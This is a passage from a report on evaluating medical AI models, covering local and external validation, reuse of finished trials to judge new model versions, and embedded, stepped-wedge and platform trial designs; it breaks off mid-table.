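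Youssef and colleagues argue that researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the patients a hospital will treat. They add that many models use data that reflect how a hospital works as well as how ill its patients are. They would be suspicious of a readmission model that worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because patients and care differ so much between these cities. They also note that Epic decided to adjust its sepsis model to each hospital's patients after criticism of the model's performance.

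Other evidence supports local testing. The health systems that Wong and colleagues studied needed widely different thresholds for Epic's sepsis model, and a hospital can find its own threshold only by testing the model on its own patients. A file format caused the Toronto model to fail in the hospital that had developed it, and a validation elsewhere might never have involved that format.

But repeated local validation also has problems. A hospital with 3,000 stays a year would have about 100 sepsis cases at the Boston rate. It could measure sensitivity only once a year, to within about 10 percentage points, so it could easily miss a moderate decline. Hospitals also need staff and technical systems for validation. El Arab and colleagues report that hospitals differ greatly in how they evaluate and monitor AI.

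Checks also become less reliable once alerts prevent some of the predicted events. A model retrained on those records may treat patients whom the alerts saved as never having been at risk. Corbin and colleagues warn that updating models without accounting for this can do more harm than good. Adjusting a model for each hospital also creates many versions, so a trial at one hospital would provide weaker evidence about the versions used elsewhere.

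External validation also helps hospitals that have not yet bought a model. The University of Michigan's evaluation of the first version of Epic's sepsis model was a local validation for its own hospital and an external one for every other. Other hospitals could learn from the result only because the researchers published it. Without external validation, each hospital might have to install a poor model to discover its faults.

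The two kinds of test therefore work better together. A hospital can reject models that perform badly elsewhere, then test the rest on its own patients. Youssef and colleagues are right that external validation should not be the final test, but that is not a good reason to abandon it.

They also claim that local validation can assess a model's clinical usefulness. That may be true once clinicians are using the model, if the hospital has a sound comparison, but not when the model is tested on past records or in silent operation, because nobody acts on its predictions.

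### How clinicians will respond

Net benefit counts every true positive as a gain, even if doctors were already treating the patient. Suppose that doctors had already recognised 40 of the 60 septic patients whom Model A flagged, but only 20 of the 70 whom Model B flagged. If only the remaining patients count as true positives, Model A's net benefit falls from 0.040 to 0.020 − 0.020 = 0 and Model B's falls from 0.030 to 0.050 − 0.040 = 0.010, so Model B would then be the better choice.

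A silent trial can partly check for this by comparing when each hidden alert occurred with when a doctor first ordered cultures or antibiotics. If most alerts come after the order, the hospital can reject the model. If most come before it, the alerts could lead to earlier treatment, but only if doctors act on them.

A hospital cannot observe how its staff respond to alerts until it shows them some, and it cannot tell from other sites' response rates what its own will be. Chan and colleagues assumed that an alert would raise the chance of a check from 10% to 60%. The 60% figure seems plausible given results from San Diego, where nurses who saw a sepsis alert chose to notify the doctor about 55% of the time. But in Kenya, clinicians fully followed only 20% of the most serious warnings from AI Consult.

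A simulation is therefore better at ruling models out than at proving that they work. The hospital can reject a model that would achieve too little even if staff responded promptly to every alert. If the result depends on how many alerts staff answer, the hospital has to measure how they respond.

Clinicians can also respond in harmful ways, such as trusting a wrong prediction or paying less attention to patients without an alert. El Arab and colleagues describe a study in which a language model improved the average accuracy of brain MRI diagnoses but also led to some incorrect changes. A silent trial of that model could have shown how many errors it made, but not how many of them doctors would have accepted.

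Kwong and colleagues surveyed families, and 68% of the 44 respondents supported the use of AI in their care. This result may help a hospital explain the model to families, but it does not predict whether a surgeon will change a decision because of the model. To find out, the hospital must show the output to at least some clinicians, and DEPLOYR can randomise which predictions they see.

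## Reusing a finished trial to judge a new model version

A finished trial of one model version contains some evidence about later versions. Researchers can run a new version on the stored data of past trial patients to see which of them it would have flagged, which is impossible with a new drug. If both versions flag a patient, the old trial has already tested what happens to patients like that one. Researchers have proposed two ways to use this evidence. BRIDGE reuses the records of patients whom both versions flag and enrols new patients only if the new version alone flags them. Chen and Oberst's method calculates the best and worst results the new version could have, without enrolling anyone.

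### How BRIDGE combines old and new patients

Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, designed BRIDGE mainly for models that select patients for a specific intervention, such as an extra scan. The trial enrols only patients whom the model flags as high-risk, and randomly assigns them to the intervention or to usual care. When a new version appears, researchers divide the patients it flags into two groups:

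- **Concordant patients**, whom both versions flag. The old trial randomised such patients, so researchers can reuse their records.
- **Discordant patients**, whom only the new version flags. The old trial did not enrol any, so researchers have to recruit them.

The effect of giving the intervention to everyone the new version flags is a weighted average:

effect = c × (effect in concordant patients) + (1 − c) × (effect in discordant patients)

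Here c is the proportion of patients flagged by the new version whom the old version also flags. The effect in concordant patients comes from the old trial, and the effect in discordant patients comes from enrolling new ones.

If the old trial was as large as a new one would need to be, and split its patients between the arms in the same ratio, the number of patients still to enrol is:

N′ = N × [(1 − c) + max(0, c − r)]

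- N is the number of patients that a trial without reuse would need.
- r is the share of the old version's flagged patients whom the new version also flags.
- max(0, c − r) is c − r if that is positive, and zero otherwise.

The 1 − c term covers the discordant patients, and the other term covers any shortage of concordant patients in the old trial. If the two versions flag equally many patients, c and r are equal and there is no shortage. But if the new version flags half as many patients as the old one, all of whom the old version also flagged, c is 100% and r is 50%. Only half of the old trial's patients are then relevant, so researchers must still enrol N/2 patients.

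### A simulated trial of breast MRI

Nercessian and colleagues simulated a trial of Mirai, a model that predicts breast cancer risk from mammograms. Women in the top 5% of predicted risk received either an extra MRI scan or mammography alone, and the main outcome was advanced cancer within three years. The researchers assumed that 2% of these women would develop cancer without the MRI and that the scan would cut this by 30%, to 1.4%. They also assumed a finished trial of ImgOnly DL, an earlier model from the same team. ImgOnly DL flagged 46.6% of the women in Mirai's top 5%.

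| | Extra MRI | Mammography alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial without reuse | 4,079 | 16,313 | 20,392 |
| Records reused from the old trial | 1,901 | 7,602 | 9,503 |
| Women still to enrol | 2,178 | 8,711 | 10,889 |

At $1,500 per scan, 1,901 fewer scans saves about $2.85 million. If the old trial were only half complete, the saving would be about $1.4 million. The cost of scans also explains why only one woman in five gets one. By the standard formula, splitting the women evenly would take only about 14,600 women in total, but 7,300 of them would need a scan.

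The saving in time could be much smaller. Mirai flags 5% of women, so finding 20,392 flagged women takes about 408,000 mammograms. With reuse, the trial needs 10,889 women whom Mirai flags and ImgOnly DL does not. About 2.7% of women fit that description, so finding enough of them also takes about 408,000 mammograms. Reuse shortens enrolment if money, staff or scanner time limits it, but not if the trial is waiting for eligible women to come in for screening. Either way, the last woman to join needs three years of follow-up.

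### How much successive models overlap

The saving depends on the overlap, which Nercessian and colleagues measured for six pairs of models. Each model flagged the 5% of cases with the highest predicted risk.

| Field and data | Old model | New model | Same prediction target | Overlap (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, mammograms | AI-Density | Mirai | No | 2.5% |
| Breast cancer, mammograms | ImgOnly DL | Mirai | Yes | 46.6% |
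| Heart disease, electrocardiograms | SEER | S4-ECG | No | 14.2% |
| Heart disease, electrocardiograms | ResNet | S4-ECG | Yes | 49.6% |
| Sepsis, health records | LSTM-Full | GRU-Full | Yes | 52.3% |
| Sepsis, health records | GRU-Dynamic | GRU-Full | Yes | 64.8% |

The overlap was much larger when both models predicted the same thing. AI-Density estimates breast density, a risk factor for cancer, while Mirai predicts cancer itself. Their overlap of 2.5% is smaller than the 5% that two unrelated lists would share by chance.

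This low overlap makes it harder to reuse existing trials. DENSE, the best-known trial of extra MRI scans, selected women by breast density and found that the scans reduced the number of cancers appearing between screening rounds. Its records would probably be of little use for a trial of Mirai, because at an overlap of 2.5%, researchers could reuse only about 500 of the 20,392 records they need. However, DENSE did not use AI-Density's top 5%, and overlap generally increases as models flag more patients, so the actual overlap may be higher.

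Even very similar models often rank different cases as highest-risk. LSTM-Full and GRU-Full were trained on the same intensive care records, with the same inputs, to predict the same event. They differ only in the type of neural network, but almost half of GRU-Full's highest-risk cases were not among LSTM-Full's. These sepsis figures appear to count hourly readings, whereas a trial enrols patients, so the overlap in patients could be higher or lower.

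Reusing more than one trial helps a little. With trials of both ImgOnly DL and AI-Density, the overlap with Mirai would rise from 46.6% to 48.2%. In the sepsis example, adding a second old model raised the overlap with GRU-Full from 64.8% to 75.2%.

### What a positive result would mean

A BRIDGE trial can succeed even if the new version's own choices are poor. If the MRI scan prevented 6 advanced cancers per 1,000 concordant women but none in discordant women, the average effect would be 0.466 × 6, or 2.8 per 1,000. The trial would still have roughly a one-in-four chance of a statistically significant result, so researchers should report the effect in discordant patients separately. But with 10,889 women, the trial would have only about a 53% chance of confirming the full expected benefit in that group.

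Reusing data can also repeat a chance error from the first trial. Suppose the scan does nothing and the first trial succeeded by chance. A new trial with no reused data, tested at the one-sided 2.5% level that Nercessian and colleagues use, would have a 2.5% chance of repeating the mistake. If 46.6% of the second trial's data come from the first, that chance rises to about 17%. The error rate is still 2.5% on average over all possible first trials, including those that fail. But developers are more likely to continue with a model whose trial succeeded, so the 17% figure is often the relevant one.

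The main BRIDGE comparison is also between the new version and usual care. A hospital that already uses the old version must decide whether to switch, and that depends partly on the patients whom only the old version flags, because they would lose the intervention. Of every 100,000 women, ImgOnly DL and Mirai each flag about 2,670 whom the other does not. Replacing one model with the other improves results only if the scan helps the women who gain it more than the women who lose it. Nercessian and colleagues note that old trial data can also help compare two versions directly. The old trial randomised the women who would lose the scan, so its data can be used to estimate what they would lose.

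An update can harm these patients systematically. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, studied a model that predicts, three hours after arrival, which emergency patients the hospital will admit. Using records of 78,475 visits, they compared ordinary retraining with an update that added laboratory results, which some patients did not yet have. Each version flagged the 20% of patients with the highest scores. Among admitted patients without laboratory results, the retrained version flagged 18.8% and the version with added data only 4.2%, even though the latter flagged more admitted patients overall. At a second hospital, the figures were 22.6% and 4.9%.

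A BRIDGE trial against usual care would not detect this loss, because it leaves out patients whom the new version no longer flags. Siddappa and colleagues found that setting separate alert thresholds for patients with and without laboratory results restored most or all of the lost alerts, with almost no drop in overall performance. Hospitals can check for this problem in past records before anyone plans a trial.

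### What has to stay the same

BRIDGE assumes that concordant patients in the old trial would have had the same results, on average, if they had joined the new one. Nercessian and colleagues provide a checklist for judging whether this is plausible.

| What should match | Evidence to check |
|---|---|
| Patients: entry rules, recruitment, disease rates, risk factors and response to treatment | Trial protocols, recruitment logs, patient characteristics, outcomes and population statistics |
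| Outcomes: definitions and methods of measurement | Endpoint definitions, follow-up procedures and rules for judging events |
| Intervention: what happens after the model flags a patient | Treatment protocols and records of the care that patients received |
| Use of the model: how far clinicians follow it, and how staff measure its inputs | Override rates, time to treatment, laboratory standards and scanner settings |

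If the mix of patients has changed but researchers know each patient's age and other relevant characteristics, they can make comparisons within groups of patients who share those characteristics. The assumption then needs to hold only within each of these groups.

The checklist is useful for ruling out reuse, but it is harder to be confident that a trial passes it. If all the concordant patients come from the old trial, the new trial cannot show whether such patients would now have different results. Researchers could enrol some as a check, but reliably detecting a fall in the cancer rate from 2% to 1.5% takes about 10,800 women per group, which is more women than reuse saves them from enrolling. Routine screening records could cover more women, but they may record cancers less consistently than a trial does.

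### Limits on a new model's effect without new patients

Chen and Oberst start from a trial that assigns groups of clinicians to different models or to no model. They calculate an upper and a lower limit for the results that a new model would have had in the same trial. Their method relies on three assumptions:

1. **Better performance does no harm for a given output.** If two models both alert on a patient, the patient does at least as well with the alert from the better model. The reasoning is that clinicians take a reliable model more seriously. Performance here is a single number, such as accuracy or the share of alerts that are correct.
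2. **One output is neutral.** When a model gives this output, usually no alert, clinicians act as they would without a model. The model's performance then makes no difference.
3. **Outcomes have known limits.** For example, the survival rate of any group lies between 0% and 100%.

For each type of patient, researchers look for a trial arm in which patients received the output that the new model would give. If the new model would not alert, they expect the same survival as in trial patients without an alert. If it would alert, they use the results of trial models that also alerted. A model as good as the new one gives the expected survival exactly, a worse one gives a lower limit and a better one gives an upper limit. If no model in the trial alerted for that type of patient, the method assumes that survival could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

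Chen and Oberst demonstrate this in their simulated hospital, where the more accurate Model A saves fewer lives than Model B. The hospital's trial has three arms: no model, a model that alerts only on type 1 patients, and a model that alerts on types 2 and 3. Models A and B were not in the trial. Both are more accurate than the two models that were, so the trial's results for patients with alerts serve as lower limits. With enough patients to ignore chance variation, the limits on survival are:

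| Patient type | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 100% (alert never tried) | 30% (no alert) |
| 1 | 94.25% to 100% | 94.25% to 100% |
| 2 | 30% (no alert) | 83.75% to 100% |
| 3 | 20% (no alert) | 73.75% to 100% |
| Average | 36.1% to 62.5% | 70.4% to 82.5% |

The worst possible result for Model B is better than the best possible result for Model A, so the hospital could choose between them without another trial. The actual survival rates in the simulation, 48.1% for Model A and 71.1% for Model B, lie within the limits. Chen and Oberst also prove that nobody can narrow these limits without further assumptions.

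### How a trial can disprove the assumptions

A trial with two models of different quality can test the assumption about performance. Researchers select the patients for whom both models would give the same output, then compare these patients' outcomes between the two arms. If they do significantly worse in the better model's arm, the assumption is false.

To test the neutral output, researchers compare patients on whom neither model would alert. Their results should be the same in both arms. An ordinary trial of one model against none can run this test, because having no model is equivalent to having one that never alerts. The comparison would show whether staff become less watchful when no alert appears, or whether they learn from the model and improve their care of other patients, as the Kenyan clinicians using AI Consult apparently did.

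Passing these tests does not prove that the assumptions are true. A small trial might miss a real difference, and a future model could affect clinicians in ways that the tested models did not. The tests also compare averages, so harm to some patients could cancel out a benefit to others.

### Raising or lowering an alert threshold

Suppose a trial tested a model that alerts on the 10% of patients with the highest scores, and the hospital is considering a higher threshold that would flag only the top 5%. The trial has data on every patient under the conditions the new threshold would create. Patients in the top 5% received alerts in one arm, and everyone else, including those who would lose their alert, went without one in the other arm. A higher threshold usually makes a larger share of alerts correct, so under the assumption about performance, the trial gives a lower limit on survival for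 patients who would still have an alert. If 80% of them survived with an alert in the trial, their true survival rate under the new threshold lies between 80% and 100%. For all patients together, the range is 5% × 20 percentage points, or 1 percentage point wide.

Lowering the threshold to flag the top 15% is much harder to evaluate. No patient in the additional 5% received an alert in either arm, so their survival could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, which adds 5 points to the range. A larger share of alerts would probably be false, so clinicians might take the existing alerts less seriously. For the original 10% of patients, the trial therefore gives an upper limit of 80% on survival but no useful lower limit, which adds another 8 points and makes the total range 13 points wide.

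Even a range of 1 point may be too wide for a decision about deaths. If 3.3% of all patients had sepsis, the estimated 1.9-point fall in the death rate among San Diego's sepsis patients would lower the death rate among all patients by only about 0.06 points.

### Why Chen and Oberst recommend trying several models

Chen and Oberst advise researchers to include several models in the same trial, preferably models that alert on different patients and differ in performance. If the simulated hospital's trial had included only the model that alerts on type 1 patients, the hospital would not know what alerts do for types 2 and 3. The limits for Model B would widen from 70.4%–82.5% to 31.1%–82.5%, and the hospital could no longer tell that Model B was better than Model A.

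Chen and Oberst reject adding an arm in which every patient triggers an alert to cover any future model, because clinicians would soon ignore such alerts. The arm would then provide little evidence about alerts from a model that clinicians trusted.

The models in a trial should also alert on some of the same patients, so that researchers can test the assumption that patients do better with an alert from the better model. Researchers could not test this in the simulated trial, because its two models never alert on the same type of patient. The models should still alert on some different patients, so that the trial covers more future models.

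Extra arms cost money, and a third arm of the same size increases enrolment by half before the trial has provided any information about future versions. The expense is reasonable for a developer that expects to update its model soon and can reuse the results, but less so for a hospital that wants to evaluate one product. The review by Fosset and colleagues describes adaptive platform trials, which can add new versions as arms and retire old ones, so researchers do not have to choose every model at the start.

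### Using correct answers to narrow the limits

When a new model would give a patient an alert that nobody tried in the trial, Chen and Oberst's method allows for any outcome, even if the alert is correct. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Chen and Oberst co-wrote, adds the assumption that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one. Suppose the new model would have alerted on a patient who got no alert in the trial. The patient's outcome in the trial is then a lower limit on how well the patient would have done with the alert if the alert would have been correct, and an upper limit if it would have been wrong.

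Zhang and colleagues also criticise the earlier assumption about performance. Clinicians who trust a good model are more likely to follow its mistakes, so a wrong alert from a good model may do more harm than the same alert from a poor one. The new method assumes that better performance improves outcomes when a prediction is correct and worsens them when it is wrong. It also allows for the possibility that clinicians trust a model more for some groups of patients than for others.

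The researchers tested both methods in simulations based on an experiment in which judges saw risk scores before deciding on bail. Outcomes were on a scale from 0 to 1. In one simulation, lowering the alert threshold raised the share of defendants with an alert from 28% to 80%. The upper and lower limits were 0.70 apart with Chen and Oberst's method and 0.33 apart with the new one. For a retrained model that flagged 46% of defendants, they were 0.36 apart with Chen and Oberst's method and 0.12 apart with the new one. The new limits contained the true value in every simulation, but the researchers chose the rules for the judges' behaviour and do not present them as realistic.

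The method can also use records from before any model was launched as a control group without alerts. In simulations that did this, the limits were 0.14 apart for a high alert threshold and 0.45 apart for a low one.

To calculate the narrower limits, researchers normally need to know the correct answer for every patient in the old trial, and the model's output must not have influenced that answer. A model that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays can meet this requirement if doctors can establish the true diagnosis later, but a sepsis model whose alerts can prevent the event it predicts does not.

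### Choosing between the methods

| | BRIDGE | Chen and Oberst | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patients | Those whom only the new version flags | None | None |
| Result | Estimate of the effect | Upper and lower limits | Usually narrower limits |
| If both versions flag a patient | Same expected result | Result can depend on the version's performance | Result can depend on performance and on whether the flag is correct |
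| Main extra requirement | Similar care and patients in both trials | Past results for most of the new version's outputs | Correct answers for all patients |

The breast MRI example shows how much BRIDGE gains from new patients. ImgOnly DL does not flag 53.4% of the women Mirai flags as high-risk, so an old trial of ImgOnly DL could not show how an MRI scan affects them. Chen and Oberst's limits on the cancer rate among Mirai's high-risk women would be more than 53 percentage points apart, which is far too wide to show the scan's expected effect of 0.6 points.

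If we also assume that the scan never increases the number of advanced cancers, its benefit in discordant women is at least zero. The average benefit would then be at least 0.28 points from the concordant women alone, provided that the old trial estimated their benefit correctly. This might be enough to justify using Mirai if the scan were cheap and harmless, but it would not show whether Mirai was better than ImgOnly DL.

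Chen and Oberst's method is most useful when an update gives almost every patient an output that the old trial already tested, as with a higher threshold. It can also show that an update is too different to judge without new patients. BRIDGE suits larger changes, as long as the overlap is big enough to make recruiting worthwhile numbers of new patients unnecessary. Nercessian and colleagues present it as a complement to the FDA's plans for approved changes, because it determines how much new patient data an update needs. The published demonstrations of both methods are simulations, so the methods are still closer to proposals than to established practice.

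### When treatment changes

All three methods can give wrong answers if care has changed since the old trial. Nercessian and colleagues give the example of tamoxifen, a drug that can prevent breast cancer. If doctors now prescribe it to more high-risk women, fewer of them will develop cancer, so MRI scans will find fewer cancers.

Suppose tamoxifen has lowered the rate of advanced cancer among high-risk women from 2% to 1.5%. If the scan still prevents 30% of these cancers, its true benefit is now 0.45 percentage points instead of 0.6. A BRIDGE trial would combine the old benefit in concordant women with the new one in discordant women, giving 0.466 × 0.6 + 0.534 × 0.45 = 0.52 points, which overstates the true benefit by about 16%.

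Chen and Oberst's limits would not widen to allow for tamoxifen either, because they describe what would have happened if the new model had been in the old trial, under the care that patients received then. By the time anyone could reuse the full results of a typical AI trial, the earliest records would be about three years old, and care may well have changed. Researchers should record treatments that might change, such as tamoxifen, so they can later compare women who had the same care.

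### When clinicians trust a new version differently

BRIDGE assumes that a flag has the same effect whichever model version raises it. This is plausible if a flag automatically leads to the offer of a scan, but less plausible for a sepsis alert, because a nurse or doctor decides whether to act on it.

For example, suppose nurses notify the doctor about 55% of the old version's alerts. The new version raises more false alarms, and nurses notify the doctor about only 40% of its alerts. If patients benefit only when the nurse notifies the doctor, the alert's benefit for patients whom both versions flag falls by about 27%. Reusing these patients' results from the finished trial would hide this decline.

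A new model version may or may not change how much clinicians trust the tool. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model decision-makers who rely on a tool less after seeing it make mistakes. If clinicians behave this way, an alert's effect on one patient depends partly on the version's errors with earlier patients. But *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. That research concerned users in general, and clinicians who deal with alerts on every shift may notice a decline sooner.

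Chen and Oberst's method allows for either response. If the new version performs worse than the old one, the old results for patients with alerts provide only an upper limit. But the method depends on choosing a measure of performance that clinicians respond to. A version could be more accurate overall but raise more false alarms, and ranking the versions by accuracy would then give the wrong limits. A short pilot that records how often clinicians follow each version would provide more direct evidence, and it would need far fewer patients than a trial that measures deaths or complications.

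### When patients or inputs change

The results of a trial in one group of patients may not apply to another. Nercessian and colleagues warn that if the old trial included too few patients from ethnic minorities or poorer backgrounds, reusing it could carry the same imbalance into the new trial. Researchers can give greater weight to the patients from these groups who did take part, but a few dozen patients cannot provide a precise estimate for a whole group. Researchers would do better to enrol more patients from that group in the new trial, even if both versions of the model flag them.

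New equipment causes a similar problem because a different scanner can change a model's score for the same patient. A woman whom both versions flagged on old images might not be flagged on new ones. Researchers should measure the overlap again on recent patients before they calculate how many to enrol.

Researchers also need the old trial's original data, such as images, heart tracings and laboratory results. If the trial stored only each patient's risk score, or did not perform a test that the new version needs, they cannot run the new version on its patients. Saving all the data that a later version might use therefore makes a trial more valuable at little cost.

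Language models are even harder to evaluate this way. Researchers could run a newer model on the notes from the Kenyan trial of AI Consult and find the visits for which both it and the trial's model would show a red signal. But two red signals can come with different advice, so matching colours would not mean that clinicians had received the same intervention. Researchers would first have to show that the differences in wording did not affect what clinicians did.

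## Faster ways to randomise

Finished trials provide little evidence about alerts that clinicians have not yet seen. Testing those alerts requires new patients, but enrolling them need not involve recruiters, consent forms and phone calls. A hospital's software can assign patients at random, show or hide the model's output and collect the results. Researchers can also randomise the order in which sites start using a model, or add new versions to a trial that is already running. These designs save work and money, but none greatly reduces the number of patients needed to detect an effect on deaths.

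### A trial inside the health record

Morrison, Overley and colleagues (2026), in *Development to implementation to evaluation*, describe PRECISE, a sepsis trial that runs entirely inside Epic's record system at six hospitals of Emory Healthcare, an Atlanta hospital group. An algorithm picks out patients who may do better with balanced fluids, whose salts are closer to those in blood, than with normal saline. The trial works as follows:

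1. A clinician's order for normal saline starts the process. The software checks that the patient is an adult with a full set of vital signs, and that someone in the emergency department has ordered a blood culture.
2. The software compares the patient's temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure with typical values for four groups of sepsis patients, and picks the closest group. Only patients in Group D, who have low blood pressure but otherwise normal vital signs, continue.
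3. The record system draws a random number, 1 for usual care or 2 for the intervention.
4. If the number is 2, a message recommends balanced fluids and offers them as alternatives. The clinician can keep the saline but has to give a reason. If the number is 1, the order goes through as usual.
5. Once a day, a program exports each patient's identifier, random number and time of randomisation, so that researchers can later link them to hospital data.

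The software screened 361,522 emergency visits, found 8,395 eligible patients and randomised the 2,012 in Group D. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, research assistants had to do the screening. The PRECISE message appeared 1,378 times, and clinicians cancelled or dismissed 26.3% of the alerts.

Before the launch, the team ran the algorithm silently on 25 patients and checked the results outside the record system. Four patients had missing vital signs, but the system had replaced the missing values with zeros and assigned these patients to a group. The team changed the rules to exclude such patients, and the next 25 classifications were all correct.

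Automation removes most of the cost of finding, enrolling and tracking patients, but researchers still have to wait for results. PRECISE began in June 2024 and paused from October 2024 to March 2025 because of a national shortage of intravenous fluids. Morrison and colleagues reported no patient outcomes in September 2026. With about 1,000 patients per group, the trial is too small to reliably detect a modest fall in deaths. Hospital records may also miss events such as a death at home or a return to a different hospital.

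PRECISE randomises only Group D, so a good result would show that the message helps these patients, but not that the algorithm chose them well, because patients in the other groups might benefit just as much. This is less likely because earlier trials in critically ill patients of all kinds found no consistent difference in deaths between the two fluids. Randomising some patients from the other groups would directly test whether they benefit as much.

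Epic's built-in rules can handle only simple calculations. A trial of a more complex model would probably need separate software, such as the DEPLOYR system that Corbin and colleagues built at Stanford.

### The INSPIRE trials of antibiotic prompts

Embedded trials can be very large. The INSPIRE trials took place at HCA Healthcare, the largest private community hospital system in the United States. They addressed the overuse of extended-spectrum antibiotics, which work against resistant bacteria that most patients don't have.

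Gohil, Septimus and colleagues (2024), in *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia*, randomised 59 hospitals. They paired hospitals with similar patients and prescribing habits, then randomised within each pair, which helps prevent the kind of imbalance that complicated the Kenyan trial. When a doctor ordered an extended-spectrum antibiotic for pneumonia, a model estimated the risk of a resistant infection. If the risk was below 10%, a prompt offered a standard antibiotic that the doctor could order with one click. The software made the same estimates in the control hospitals but did not display them.

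The main outcome was the use of extended-spectrum antibiotics in the first three days in hospital. Two such drugs on the same day counted as two days of treatment.

| | Before, per 1,000 patient-days | During the trial | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine care (30 hospitals) | 633.0 | 615.2 | −3% |
| Prompts (29 hospitals) | 613.9 | 428.5 | −30% |

After allowing for the small fall in the control hospitals, the researchers estimated a reduction of 28.4% (95% confidence interval 22.2% to 34.1%). The analysis covered 96,451 patients, including 44,780 from the period when the prompts were live. Length of stay and time to intensive care transfer did not differ significantly.

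A second trial ran in 59 hospitals over the same period. *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Urinary Tract Infection* (2024) reports a 17.4% reduction among 127,403 patients. *In INSPIRE Trials, Automated Prompts Reduced Unnecessary Prescribing of Extended-Spectrum Antibiotics* (NIH Collaboratory, 2025) reports significant reductions in two later trials, of abdominal and skin infections. Those two trials covered more than 300,000 patients in 92 hospitals (NIH Collaboratory, *New Podcast Explores INSPIRE Trial Results and Drivers of Intervention Success*, 2025).

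The pneumonia trial is much better evidence for the value of prompts than for the value of prediction. The model classified more than 96% of patients as low-risk, so a prompt that recommended standard antibiotics for everyone would almost always have given the same advice. The individual estimates may have made the advice more convincing, though. Hospitals with prompts also received extra training, feedback reports and monthly coaching calls, and the trial measured the combined effect of the prompts and this support.

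Doctors in these hospitals initially chose an extended-spectrum antibiotic for 26.1% of patients, compared with 35.5% in the control hospitals. Much of the reduction apparently came before doctors saw a prompt for the patient they were treating, because training or earlier prompts had changed their habits. A trial that randomised individual patients would have missed much of this benefit.

Although the trial was embedded, its results took five and a half years to arrive. HCA began phasing in the prompts in October 2018, the trial ended in June 2020 and the results appeared in April 2024. More than two thirds of that time passed after the trial ended.

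### Two trials of deterioration alerts

INSPIRE measured prescribing, but an embedded trial can also measure deaths. CONCERN is an early warning system that uses machine learning to analyse nurses' notes and measurements in real time. Its trial randomised 74 hospital units in two health systems and covered about 60,000 admissions. According to NEJM Journal Watch, in-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in units without it, a difference of one death per 250 admissions.

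In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, researcher Sarah Rossetti says the system makes nurses' expert instincts visible to the whole care team. So an alert that repeats what a nurse suspects can still be useful if it reaches a doctor who did not know. But a 42% reduction in deaths is remarkably large for a warning system, and a second trial would be worthwhile before other hospitals count on a benefit of that size.

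*A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) tested a display of patients' predicted risk and found no difference in a combined measure of deaths and emergencies. Clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with displays, and the analysis excluded these patients. If staff moved patients because they were getting worse, the remaining groups were no longer fully comparable. Randomising patients by software doesn't prevent this problem if staff can change who receives the intervention.

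### Short repeated comparisons

A hospital can also run a series of short trials, each testing one feature of an alert, such as its wording, its threshold or who receives it. The software uses the current design for half the patients and a new one for the rest. After a few weeks or months, the hospital keeps the better design and tests another change.

Suppose nurses notify the doctor for 55% of alerts, as in San Diego, and the hospital hopes to raise this to 65% with new wording. It would need about 370 alerts for each wording. With 20,000 stays a year and 140 alerts per 1,000 stays, as in the Boston study, it could finish in about 14 weeks, which is fast enough to keep up with most model updates.

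Such trials are quick because they measure what clinicians do, so they do not show whether patients benefit. Comparing two designs also does not show whether either is better than no alert, unless the hospital randomises some patients to a third group without alerts. Repeated testing also produces false positives. If a hospital tests ten changes that make no difference, each with a 5% false-positive rate, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to make a difference. The hospital should therefore repeat any important comparison before relying on it.

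Even a modest trial can detect a large change in how care is delivered. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised quality improvement project with 598 sepsis patients in one emergency department. A warning flag combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Because the project tested the flag and the message together, a second short comparison could show whether the message was responsible.

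### Stepped-wedge rollouts

Hospital groups often introduce software at one site after another. A stepped-wedge trial turns this into an experiment by randomising the order. Every site starts without the model and ends with it, so no site has to give it up permanently. Here is an invented example in which the alert has no effect, but deaths are falling everywhere for other reasons:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
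|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | Off | On | On | On | On |
| Hospital B | Off | Off | On | On | On |
| Hospital C | Off | Off | Off | On | On |
| Hospital D | Off | Off | Off | Off | On |
| Death rate at every hospital | 10% | 9.5% | 9% | 8.5% | 8% |

If the hospitals are the same size, the average death rate is 9.5% with the alert off and 8.5% with it on. The useless alert appears to prevent one death per 100 patients because most of the "on" periods come later, when death rates are lower anyway. Comparing hospitals within the same period removes the error. The result therefore depends partly on how well the analysis separates the alert's effect from the trend.

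This was a concern in SCREEN, the Saudi trial of a rule-based sepsis alert that wards switched on in nine steps. According to Critical Care Reviews, the trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, a period that included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

A stepped-wedge design avoids the cost of installing a model everywhere at once and makes it easier to persuade sites to take part. It does not shorten the trial, and the model should stay the same throughout. If a new version replaced the old one in period 4 of the example, only hospital D would still be without alerts, and only for that period, so the hospitals could learn very little from the trial about the version they were about to keep.

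### When a new version joins a platform trial

Fosset and colleagues recommend adaptive platform trials, which can add each new model version as an arm under rules set in advance. Versions tested at the same time can share a control group, so testing two versions takes three groups instead of the four required for two separate trials.

The main difficulty is that some control patients joined the trial before the new version was added. Suppose a platform trial starts with usual care and version 1, and adds version 2 after a year. Each arm enrols 1,000 patients a year. The death rate falls by 2 percentage points in the second year because treatment has improved.

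| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 12% | 10% | 11% |
| Version 1 | 11% | 9% | 10% |
| Version 2 | – | 10% | 10% |

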